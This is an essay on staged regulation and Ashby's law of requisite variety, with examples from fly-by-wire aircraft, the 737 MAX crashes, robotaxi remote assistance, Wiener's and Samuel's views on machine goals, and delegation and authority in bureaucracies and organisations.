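In older aircraft, steel cables connected the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which move the surfaces. Fehrm (2016), in *Bjorn's Corner*, writes that the signal carries the pilot's intentions and that the computers also change how the aircraft naturally behaves. In Ashby's diagram, the pilot is the controller C and the computers are the regulator R. For example, if the pilot commands the nose to rise by 3° per second, the computers calculate many times a second how to move the surfaces to achieve this.

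This form of staged regulation compensates for the pilot's slow reactions. The X-29's computers corrected errors that doubled in about a tenth of a second, so its pilots had only to fly an aircraft that seemed stable. If the computers had failed, the pilots could not have taken over, and Stein says bluntly that in such an aircraft the pilot must then eject or die.

The pilot also loses a source of information. Broos explains in the Dutch magazine Delft Integraal that pilots could feel through the steel cables how the air pushed on the control surfaces. The first electrical systems removed this feeling, and later ones had to imitate it. The two layers also share the same control surfaces, which can move only so fast, so a pilot who makes large, rapid movements may use up the speed that the computers need to keep the aircraft stable. Designers therefore limit the pilot's commands.

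Even very good electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so engineers install several copies and take a majority vote of their outputs. With 2f + 1 copies, the working ones are still a majority after f failures. If each of three copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million.

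Voting does not help if all the copies contain the same mistake. The X-29 had three digital computers and three simpler analogue ones as a backup. The Airbus A320, a fly-by-wire airliner that is stable even without its computers, has four channels. Two use one make of processor and two use another, and different teams wrote the software in different programming languages. Mixing designs in this way makes a shared mistake less likely, but it also makes it harder to decide how much disagreement counts as a failure.

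### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157.

The function, called MCAS, was meant to act when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was too high. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5° over about nine seconds. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

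According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), a replacement sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 21° too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with an electric trim switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch because the sensor reading was still wrong. The captain countered it more than 20 times. After the first officer took over, the corrections became too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

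Two cut-out switches between the pilots' seats would have disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. The crew could then have adjusted the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used these switches and reached their destination safely.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. It expected pilots to recognise any unwanted movement of the stabiliser within a few seconds and use the cut-out switches, whatever the cause. But the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, giving the crew several other problems to investigate. An alert meant to warn of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft, because Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional display. A US House of Representatives committee (2020)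 found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator.

The Lion Air crew had enough power, since their trim switch could undo each push, and the cut-out switches gave them the leverage to end the problem. They lacked the information they needed to connect the repeated movements with the cut-out switches. More time would have helped only if they had used it to make that connection.

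The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing and the US aviation regulator had warned airlines about the fault and the cut-out switches, so they had more information than the Lion Air crew. They used the switches, but too late to correct the stabiliser by hand. It was already tilted nose-down, and with the engines still at take-off thrust, the aircraft was so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew turned the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report (2022) gave too little weight to the crew's failure to reduce thrust.

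If two sensors disagree, one of them is wrong, but identifying which by majority vote would require a third. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It also acts only once for each high reading, and its force is limited so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi drives itself, but it can request help from a person in an office when a situation is confusing, such as an unusual road closure. The person could in principle steer the car over the mobile network. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical delay in one direction at 150 milliseconds for its US offices and 250 for those abroad. For someone abroad, the delays in seeing the road and in steering the car would add up to half a second, on top of their own reaction time. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in that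 half second. Advice such as "use the left lane around the lorry" can stay correct for much longer.

Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that remote staff at Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, can only give information and advice. The lorry is designed to pull over safely if nobody answers. Tesla wrote to the senator that its staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Waymo's letter describes a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, which the company had used only in training.

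In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The vehicles drove more than four million miles a week. Even if every assistant had steered a car without a break at 25 miles per hour, they would have covered only about 7% of that distance. The staffing figures support Waymo's claim that its cars mostly drive themselves, but they do not show how often the cars need advice. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that the rate per mile was falling and that its cars resolved the vast majority of requests before anyone answered.

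The companies also say that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but a car often asks for help when it lacks the information to judge the situation itself, so it may not recognize bad advice. A faster connection does not solve this problem. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a case that US accident investigators examined, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

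A small staff can serve many cars only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,500 cars each need help about once an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. On average, 12.5 assistants are busy, and a staff of 25 is nearly always enough. If all the cars need help at once, those 25 assistants take half an hour to respond to them all.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and slow responses added to the congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars. People had to retrieve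 cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At a public hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car.

More staff would have shortened the queue, but because most of these requests had the same cause, the message "the power is out in this part of the city" could have answered many of them at once. Waymo ended the emergency in a similar way, with a single instruction to the whole fleet to pull over and park. It then updated its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. In terms of the law of requisite variety, the company had been using thousands of separate responses against a disturbance that needed only a few. Zoox, another robotaxi company, has a different safeguard. It told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number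 of available robotaxis.

Such measures become more important as fleets grow. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, because Waymo's assistants respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that error does not trigger a request. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones, and that the company paused freeway rides everywhere.

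## Controllers that build other controllers

Seventy people can look after 3,000 robotaxis because other people have already built machines that do nearly all the driving. Ashby spent the last two chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* on arrangements like this, in which a controller is responsible for more regulation than it could carry out itself. He explains them as staged regulation, where a first regulator, R1, builds or chooses a second, R2, which then does the regulating. R2 can have a greater capacity than R1 without breaking the law of requisite variety.

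### Design as selection

Ashby treated designing a machine as selecting it from all the machines the designer might have made. A shopper who picks one of three radios, an engineer who picks one of three circuits and a listener who sets a three-way switch on a finished radio all make the same amount of selection, log₂ 3 or 1.58 bits. Ashby suggested imagining that the designer has to give every instruction by telephone. The amount of design is then the number of bits the call has to carry.

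The amount of design in a machine depends on the alternatives it was chosen from as well as on the machine itself. One of Ashby's exercises asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If an artist sets each of 15,000 dots to one of ten intensities, the answer is about 49,800 bits. If the Queen picks one of three finished designs, the answer is 1.58 bits, even if the resulting stamp is the same.

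Several selectors can share a selection. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. A 2-bit selection can fix the suit, which leaves 13 cards. A 3-bit selection can then divide those 13 cards into at most eight groups, so it cannot always single out one card. Another source, such as a second person or a coin toss, has to supply at least 0.7 bits more. The total selection cannot exceed the sum of its stages, but the stages can draw on different sources. For example, a gardener who picks a sieve has selected what will separate stones from soil and does not have to examine any stones.

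### The thermostat and the mechanics

Suppose a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between raising and lowering the temperature. Someone who makes them by hand for a year makes 36,500 one-bit selections. Ashby supposed that the same person could instead make a thermostat by making selections totalling 1,000 bits. The thermostat would then make 36,500 bits of correct selections over the year, an amplification of about 36 times.

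The 1,000 bits are an illustrative figure, and the ratio depends on how long the thermostat lasts. The ratio is 1 after ten days and 365 after ten years. The 36,500 bits are a maximum. If nine corrections in ten raise the temperature, each has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the year's total is about 17,000 bits.

The extra bits come from the bath, through the thermometer, which provides information about each disturbance as it happens. The maker supplies only a short rule, which is enough because the same few kinds of disturbance keep recurring. Someone who used a timer instead would have to supply all 36,500 corrections in advance.

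In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot do this by adjusting the controls themselves, but they may succeed if they work as mechanics maintaining air conditioners. Ashby gave no figures for the workload, but suppose each room needs a one-minute adjustment every ten minutes. The rooms need 12,000 adjustments an hour, and the men can make only 1,200. If each room instead has an air conditioner that breaks down once in 100 days on average, the men have only 20 repairs to make a day, or one each.

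If each adjustment is a choice of up or down for temperature and another for humidity, the air conditioners' selections total 576,000 bits a day. Finding a broken machine among 2,000 takes 11 bits, and finding the faulty part among 32 takes another 5, so the mechanics' selections total about 320 bits a day. Like Waymo's remote assistance, this arrangement works only if the machines don't all need help at once.

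Ashby added that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy might claim to be a third-level regulator of the rooms. The doctor helps keep the temperature steady but has no influence on what that temperature is.

The same is partly true of anyone who relies on staged regulation. Staged regulation greatly increases how much disturbance someone can block, but not how many outcomes they can choose between. The thermostat can counter 36,500 bits of disturbance in a year, but if its dial has 16 settings, turning the dial is a 4-bit choice. Even someone who designs the thermostat with 1,000 bits of instructions can choose between at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of running the bath. In Ashby's terms, staged regulation amplifies regulation but not control.

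The law of requisite variety still applies to R2. If a heating system is too weak for a blizzard, as in an example from Chin and colleagues, choosing it carefully does not make it stronger.

Some of the supplementary information comes from earlier designers. Ashby imagined someone whose equipment suffers hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second, far too many to correct by hand. That person can solve the problem by ordering a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue that also offers a television set and a frequency changer, and choosing one of the three items takes 1.58 bits of information. Ashby admitted that the buyer blatantly depends on the manufacturer, but thought this no more blatant than a crane driver's dependence on a power supply.

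The gain is easy to overstate if one leaves out what the first selector already knew. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby describes someone choosing between two plumbers, Brown and Green, a 1-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection. But unless the secretary knows that Brown and Green are the only candidates, the request for Green has to carry all 15.6 bits. Most of those bits come from the first selector's earlier knowledge of the two names, and the secretary adds only the number.

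### Selection by halving

A regulator for a large system may also be large, and finding the right one among all the possibilities can look hopeless. Ashby compared this to looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which by his count contains about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing them one at a time, at a million a second, would take about 3 × 10⁵⁹ years. But someone who could ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would need only 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second.

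Halving works only if the searcher can test a whole group of alternatives at once. Suppose a machine has 50 inputs with 25 settings each, and only one of the roughly 10⁷⁰ combinations is right. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, and the searcher can check each part separately, 1,250 trials are enough. But if the machine gives no sign of success until every setting is right, a combination with 49 correct settings looks the same as one with none, and the searcher has to try the combinations one by one.

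Dividing a problem into parts shortens the search far more than testing faster does. Ashby considered a problem with 1,000 components that can each take 100 values, which gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Testing one combination a second would take about 10²⁰⁰⁰ seconds, and testing a million every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸⁸ seconds. If the components can be chosen independently, 100,000 trials are enough, which take a little over a day at one a second.

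Ashby called a system that divides in this way reducible, and noted that people rely on this property constantly. Turning a page, for example, does not move the table or change the lights. He expected social and economic systems to be partly reducible too, but acknowledged that nobody had explored the question adequately. They may be less reducible than he expected, since a change in wages can affect prices, employment and tax revenue together.

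A search can also be quick if small changes have small effects, because the searcher can then follow signs of improvement, as in the children's game of "hot or cold". Aircraft designers can often improve a wing this way. The method works less well in chess, where moving a rook by one square can change who is winning.

### Amplifying intelligence

Ashby thought that staged selection could amplify intelligence as well as regulation. He argued that solving a problem, such as a puzzle or an intelligence-test question, means selecting a right answer from the possible ones, so "intellectual power" may be the same as the power of appropriate selection. Since selection can be amplified, so can intelligence. Ashby noted that a workman with powered tools commands about 10,000 times the power of his own muscles, and that the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. The IQ figure has no real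 meaning, because IQ scores compare people with one another, but it shows the scale of Ashby's ambition.

Generating possible answers is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length. Ashby calculated that the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, produce this equation more than 100,000 times a second. They produce each false equation of the same length just as often, so the hard part is rejecting the false ones.

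Ashby's homeostat searched for stable connections by rejecting unstable ones. It consisted of four connected electrical units, each with a needle. If the needles did not settle at the centre, a selector changed the connections, using a table of random numbers that provided about 300,000 combinations. The selector stopped when a combination kept the needles at the centre. Ashby had built in this test but did not know which combination would pass it. Once the connections were right, the units themselves corrected small pushes on the needles, so the selector, itself a regulator, had produced another regulator.

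Ashby proposed connecting a much larger machine of this kind to an economy. People would set the conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The machine would then search for a stable arrangement that met them all. If it searched in the real economy, people would have to live through the failed trials. Ashby recommended searching in a model where possible, but the results would only be as good as the model.

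Ashby's evidence that such amplification can happen was the mammalian brain. Genes could specify an animal's responses directly, but in mammals they build a brain that learns many of them. The human genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genes cannot specify each one. Chance and experience help determine what the genes leave unspecified. In his introduction to a 1981 reprint of Ashby's paper, Conant concluded that the true designer of a machine is its explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information.

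The brain also shows how the first regulator could have arisen without another regulator to build it. Natural selection needs no regulator to plan it, and it can produce regulators because organisms that regulate themselves well tend to survive.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* applies the idea to chess. If a programmer lists all the good moves, the program can be no better than the programmer. A program that works out more alternatives and records its successes and failures can surpass the programmer. Chess suits this method unusually well because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, even if they could not have found the moves that led to it.

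### What the argument assumes

Ashby's argument, with the assumptions it needs in practice, runs as follows:

1. Making a regulator means selecting it from the possible machines.
2. Selection can happen in stages, and later stages can use information that the first controller does not have.
3. The disturbances repeat or follow a pattern, so a short specification can produce the right response to many of them.
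4. The first controller can tell a good regulator from a bad one.
5. The regulator keeps the goal for which the controller selected it.
6. That goal is what the controller really wants.

The first three steps show that R2 can have more capacity than R1. They are sound, though the third has exceptions. One is Ashby's example of an observatory that prepares for a supernova, which the director is unlikely to see twice. If a machine responds to only one event, repetition cannot make up for what it took to build. The last three assumptions determine whether R2's extra capacity helps R1, and they are harder to guarantee.

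Recognising a good regulator usually takes less skill than building one. The owner of a water bath can test a thermostat by reading a thermometer, without knowing how the thermostat works. But a thermostat that makes 100 corrections a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong has a 90% chance of passing a one-day trial without a mistake, though it will make about 36 mistakes a year. Missing this fault hardly matters for a water bath, but it would matter for a machine whose first mistake could kill someone.

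Having more candidates makes the test harder. If 1,024 people predict ten rises and falls of a share price by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all ten right. An employer who hires that person has chosen someone who was merely lucky. Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) states that neither people nor machines can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. This limit applies to R1's choice of R2 as much as to anything R2 does later.

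Even a well-chosen R2 may not keep its goal. A thermostat's thermometer can drift as it ages, so that the thermostat holds the wrong temperature just as precisely as it held the right one. A monthly check against a second thermometer, with the answer "right" or "wrong", takes only 12 bits a year, so supervision can require much less information than regulation. R2 may also learn the wrong goal from the environment that supplies its extra information. For example, newly hatched geese follow the first large moving thing they see, which is normally their mother but can be a person.

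If the goal is wrong, a more capable R2 makes matters worse. Someone who adjusts a bath by hand using a thermometer that reads 2 °C too high may notice that the water feels cold, but an automatic thermostat with the same thermometer will repeat the error 36,500 times a year. Ashby's economic machine might reach its target of ten violent crimes a week by finding an arrangement in which the police record fewer crimes.

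*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from the cost of unsaleable bottles before discovering that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener accepts that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but warns that the understanding could come too late to be useful. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, draughts programs could already beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener argues that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its makers have to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they "really desire".

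The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who had written a well-known draughts program at IBM, disagreed in the journal Science later that year. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will of its own, and that the intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel's account fits the draughts program, whose only goal, winning, came from its programmer. It also fits the bottle factory, where the decision to keep producing follows directly from the owner's instruction. But it does not answer Wiener's worry, because the owner is still ruined by the goal they set. And the more R2 learns from its environment, the less its later behaviour depends on rules anyone specified, which is also how it comes to exceed its designer.

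## Control in human hierarchies

Company directors, generals and heads of government also rely on staged regulation, by appointing other people to regulate on their behalf. Unlike a thermostat, these appointees have personal interests and may know far more about the work than the person giving the orders. They can also misreport what they know or refuse an order.

### The dictator and the general

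Ashby argued that, by the law of requisite variety, Hitler's power of regulation "amounted to just 1 man-power", although people often said that his control over Germany was total. Ashby admitted that this claim still had to be tested and thought its main virtue was that it was exact.

The claim is plausible if regulation means offsetting disturbances in person. A ruler who answers one yes-or-no question a minute for 12 hours makes 720 bits of selection a day. If each of 80 million subjects makes one unpredictable yes-or-no choice a day, their choices have a variety of 80 million bits, over 100,000 times as much.

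But this way of counting ignores how much each selection changes. The decision to invade Poland was a yes-or-no choice, so it counts for at most 1 bit. The claim also leaves out staged regulation. The historian Ian Kershaw argues that many Nazi officials "worked towards the Führer", guessing what Hitler would want and doing it without orders. Hitler therefore did not have to think of every measure himself, though the officials' guesses determined many of the details.

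A dictator can also use force to reduce the number of disturbances. Hitler's government banned trade unions and rival parties in 1933, so it no longer had to deal with strikes and opposition campaigns one at a time.

However, fear can stop bad news from reaching the top. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials under pressure to meet impossible targets reported enormous harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain, when the true figure was about 200 million. Its leaders did not know how much grain there was, and they took it from villages that did not have enough to eat. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

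Ashby's general has a similar problem even with honest subordinates, because the signallers can report only a small part of the enemy's 10 million bits a day. Hiring more signallers would not be enough, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits a day, which is less than seven of the ten can already report.

Delegation would help. Twenty-eight officers, each dictating as fast as the general, could together match the enemy's variety if 174 signallers kept them informed. The general could still send each of ten divisional commanders 36,000 bits a day, or about 3,000 words. An order such as "hold the bridge until noon" takes far fewer words, because the commander decides where each platoon digs in. If the commander is able and willing, the general then controls whether the division defends the bridge, but not how.

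### Why subordinates gain power

Max Weber's essay *Bureaucracy*, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, describes modern officials as trained specialists who work full time, follow general rules and keep written files. Weber compared a political leader facing such officials to an amateur facing experts. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but by Weber's account his officials ignored them because they saw them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber also thought officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and rulers try to reduce that advantage by consulting rival experts.

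Frederick's decrees probably failed partly because his officials had a motive to obstruct him, and not only because they knew more than he did. Many Prussian officials came from landowning families that profited from serfdom. Calhoun observes that bureaucratic inertia often frustrates heads of organisations who want dramatic changes, but he partly defends it as a protection against change for its own sake.

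People without specialist training can also have power over their superiors. In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic traced the power of low-ranking people such as secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates to their control over access to people, information and "instrumentalities" (equipment, money and other resources). A director's secretary, for example, can decide which callers get through. Mechanic also considered how long people had been in the organisation, how central their position was and how easy they were to replace. In one mental hospital he discussed, doctors relied on ward attendants to take over some of their duties. Attendants could withhold information and cooperation from a doctor who did not give them a say in running the ward.

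In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described France's state tobacco factories, where rules fixed nearly everything, including pay, promotion and who did which job. Machine breakdowns were the main unpredictable event, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. Production workers and supervisors therefore depended on the maintenance workers, who had no formal authority over either group. The maintenance workers protected their position by passing on their skills by word of mouth, and the written repair instructions had disappeared from the factories.

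Crozier concluded that people have power when they control an uncertainty that matters to others. This power depends on both information and leverage. If a supervisor had learned to diagnose a fault but still lacked permission to repair it, the maintenance workers would have kept much of their power.

Adding rules does not necessarily return control to the top of a hierarchy. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier discusses the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's finding that supervisors and workers both use rules as bargaining tools, since either side can insist on a rule or agree to overlook it. Workers who resent an order can follow every safety rule so exactly that work almost stops. Gouldner also described a vicious circle in which impersonal rules ease the tensions of close supervision but keep workers' motivation low, so managers still need to supervise them closely.

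An official who does only what the rules require gains protection from superiors and subordinates but stops communicating with both, according to Baripedia's *Sociological criticism of the bureaucratic model*. Crozier argued that in such an organisation, the people who make decisions lack first-hand knowledge of the problems, while those who have it cannot decide. Changing the organisation chart may not solve this because, according to La Vie des idées's summary of Crozier's view, members of any formal organisation will rework it and try to turn it to their advantage.

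### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models mathematically how information affects authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often approve whatever the board proposes.

Suppose the head of a chain of shops and a local manager have to choose a site for a new shop. One site would give the head a profit of B, and one would give the manager a private benefit of b, such as a better career. These are the same site with probability α. If they differ, neither person gains anything from the other's favourite. Some of the remaining sites would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. The head has probability E of learning what all the sites are worth, and the manager has probability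 e. Each can raise this probability by working harder, but the extra work is a burden.

If the head keeps formal authority, the head's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of effort.

A head who knows the sites chooses the most profitable one. A head who does not know them approves the manager's proposal, because it is profitable with probability α and never causes a loss. In that case, the manager has real authority.

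If the head gives formal authority to the manager, the head's expected payoff is

eαB + (1 − e)EB − cost of effort.

The manager now chooses if informed, and otherwise accepts the head's suggestion.

Delegation gives the manager a stronger reason to investigate. When the head has the final say, raising e benefits the manager in proportion to (1 − E)b, because an informed head ignores the manager's proposal. Under delegation, the benefit is proportional to (1 − αE)b, which is larger. The head therefore gets more initiative from the manager but loses control over the choice of site.

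For example, suppose B and b are both 100, and learning the sites' values with probability x costs each person 100x². The table shows the results when each person responds as well as possible to the other.

| Chance that both prefer the same site | Who has formal authority | Head learns the values | Manager learns the values | Head's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | head | 38% | 31% | 39.1 |
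| 80% | manager | 31% | 38% | 39.8 |
| 50% | head | 43% | 29% | 32.7 |
| 50% | manager | 29% | 43% | 29.6 |

The head should delegate if their interests agree 80% of the time, but not if they agree only half the time.

A head who keeps formal authority may also lose little by being overworked. If investigating takes the head twice as much effort in the 80% case, the head learns the values only 17% of the time. But the manager, who now expects less interference, learns them 42% of the time, and the head's payoff falls only from 39.1 to 38.9. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including urgent decisions, several superiors who must agree before they intervene, and a superior's reputation for leaving minor matters alone.

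The subordinate may also have a reason to hide information. If the head has formal authority, the manager gains from a better-informed head only if α is greater than e. If they agreed only 20% of the time in the example, the manager would learn the values 26% of the time and would do better to withhold hints that made the head's search easier. Under delegation, the manager always benefits from a better-informed head, because the manager can ignore unwelcome advice.

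These results apply when nobody knows in advance what the right action is. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know what counts as wrongdoing and closer checking improves behaviour. Their basic model also assumes that the subordinate does not respond to money, though they show how to add pay to the model.

### Filters and amplifiers of variety

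The British management theorist Stafford Beer used the law of requisite variety to design organisations. His viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), has five functions:

1. Operating units do the organisation's work.
2. Coordination stops the units from getting in each other's way.
3. Day-to-day management divides resources among the units and audits them.
4. Planning watches the outside world and prepares for the future.
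5. Policy decides what the organisation is for and settles conflicts between present and future needs.

Each operating unit needs the same five functions on a smaller scale, so it can solve most problems itself.

In Beer's account, managers cope with excess variety by filtering the information that comes up to them and amplifying the decisions they send down. Suppose a chain has 200 shops with 5,000 products each, which produces a million stock figures a day. If the shops report only products that have run out, and one in 1,000 has run out, the director gets 1,000 figures. If shop managers solve 99% of these shortages themselves, the director has to deal with ten. The director can also amplify a single decision by setting up a training course that improves responses in every shop.

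An amplifier does not always add variety. A director who sends the same order to 200 shops extends the order's reach, but the shops still have only one response between them. The shops gain more responses only if their managers can adapt the order to local conditions, and the director then loses some control over what the shops do.

Filters can also remove the wrong information. A report on empty shelves does not show that a manager is stealing from the till, and whoever designs the report decides what the director will not see. Gershenson notes that an organisation's environment may instead have "insufficient" variety, which managers should try to increase. For instance, a shop with only one supplier could look for others.

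Between 1971 and 1973, Beer helped Chile's socialist government build Cybersyn, a system meant to apply his ideas on a national scale. Nationalised factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and software was meant to detect unusual changes. A factory would have time to solve its own problem before the next level of management received an alert. During a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the lorries it still had. Cybersyn was still unfinished when the armed forces overthrew the government in September 1973.

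The philosopher Werner Ulrich objected in 1981 that Beer's model leaves out whose purposes an organisation serves, so it could help an autocrat as easily as a democracy. This is a fair criticism of the model as a guide to politics, though a telephone network could also help either one. A more practical problem is that managers rarely measure the variety they face, so a consultant can blame any failure on a lack of requisite variety.

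### The limits of a strict hierarchy

Yaneer Bar-Yam, whose work on scale and complexity also covers armies, argues that a strict hierarchy cannot coordinate behaviour more complex than one person can handle. The argument has four steps:

1. In a strict hierarchy, people communicate only with their own superior and their own subordinates.
2. Any coordination between two branches has to pass through someone above both of them.
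3. That person can handle only a limited amount of information.
4. Behaviour that requires every branch to coordinate with the others therefore cannot be more complex than the person at the top can handle.

Suppose a company has ten departments, and each pair has to settle three matters a day. The 45 pairs produce 135 matters, and if each takes ten minutes, a director who settles them all needs 22.5 hours a day. If the departments settle them directly with each other, each department spends 4.5 hours a day on its 27 matters. Bar-Yam concludes that organisations facing complex demands have to replace some of their hierarchy with sideways connections.

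The limit applies only to behaviour that needs coordination from the top. A thousand shop assistants can serve a thousand customers in different ways without telling the director. The director can also settle many matters in advance with a general rule. If departments keep competing for meeting rooms, a shared booking calendar can resolve most of the conflicts without involving anyone at the top. This is another example of staged regulation, which the fourth step leaves out if "handle" means dealing with each case personally.

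Sideways connections also have drawbacks. Linking every pair in a group of a thousand people takes 499,500 connections, while a hierarchy needs only 999. Departments that talk directly may also disagree, and somebody then needs the authority to decide. Hardly any real organisation is as strict as Bar-Yam's hierarchy, since staff in different branches telephone each other and eat lunch together. His argument therefore supports allowing such contact more than it supports abolishing managers.

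### Procurement officers in Punjab

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when authority moves down a hierarchy. They worked with the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, and studied officers who buy ordinary supplies for government offices. After a purchase, the officer sends the paperwork to the Accountant General's office, an independent auditor that must approve it before the seller is paid. The auditor has power mainly because it can delay approval by asking for more documents.

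In 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 took part:

- The control group continued as before.
- The autonomy group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without prior approval, and a list of the only documents that the auditor could require for other purchases.
- The incentive group competed for bonuses based on value for money. The best 7.5% of officers earned two months' extra salary, the next 22.5% one month's, the next 45% half a month's and the rest nothing.
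- The fourth group received both autonomy and incentives.

The incentives began in the first year and the autonomy in the second. The researchers recorded more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard products, such as printing paper and cleaning materials, and adjusted the prices for quantity and exact type to make them comparable.

Autonomy reduced prices by about 9% without changing what the officers bought. The savings from this group would have paid for five schools or 75 hospital beds. Incentives alone reduced prices by about 3%, too little to distinguish from chance.

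The effects of autonomy and incentives depended on the auditor. Unspent budgets lapse at the end of the financial year, so Bandiera and colleagues treated a high share of approvals in the final month as a sign that an auditor was holding up purchases. Autonomy reduced prices by up to 20% under the slowest auditors but had no effect where this share was below 22%. Incentives reduced prices by 6% under prompt auditors but had no effect once the share reached 48%. Officers offered a bonus could do little about prices if sellers charged more because they expected late payment.

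The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the average effects. But it fits their model, in which officers and auditors can each be "aligned" with the public interest or "misaligned" through corruption or laziness. The table shows the prices they used to illustrate the model, where 100 is the lowest price a seller would accept.

| | No auditor | Aligned auditor | Misaligned auditor |
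|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Misaligned officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

If half the officers are misaligned, the average price without auditors is 111.5. Adding auditors who are all aligned lowers it to 106.5. But if half the auditors are also misaligned, and officers and auditors are paired at random, the average rises to 121.5. In this example, an extra layer of control is harmful when the supervisors are no more trustworthy than the people they supervise.

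These results don't show that officials can go unchecked, because auditors still examined the cash purchases after the end of the year. VoxDev's *Autonomy* suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous checks of this kind. The products were also easy to compare, and cheating on a contract to build a hospital may be much harder to detect afterwards than overpaying for paper.

### Discretion and monitoring elsewhere

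*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) also found benefits from discretion, in a study of about 4,700 projects run by the Nigerian civil service. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more monitoring and incentives completed fewer. This is only a correlation, and managers may monitor more closely when projects are already going badly.

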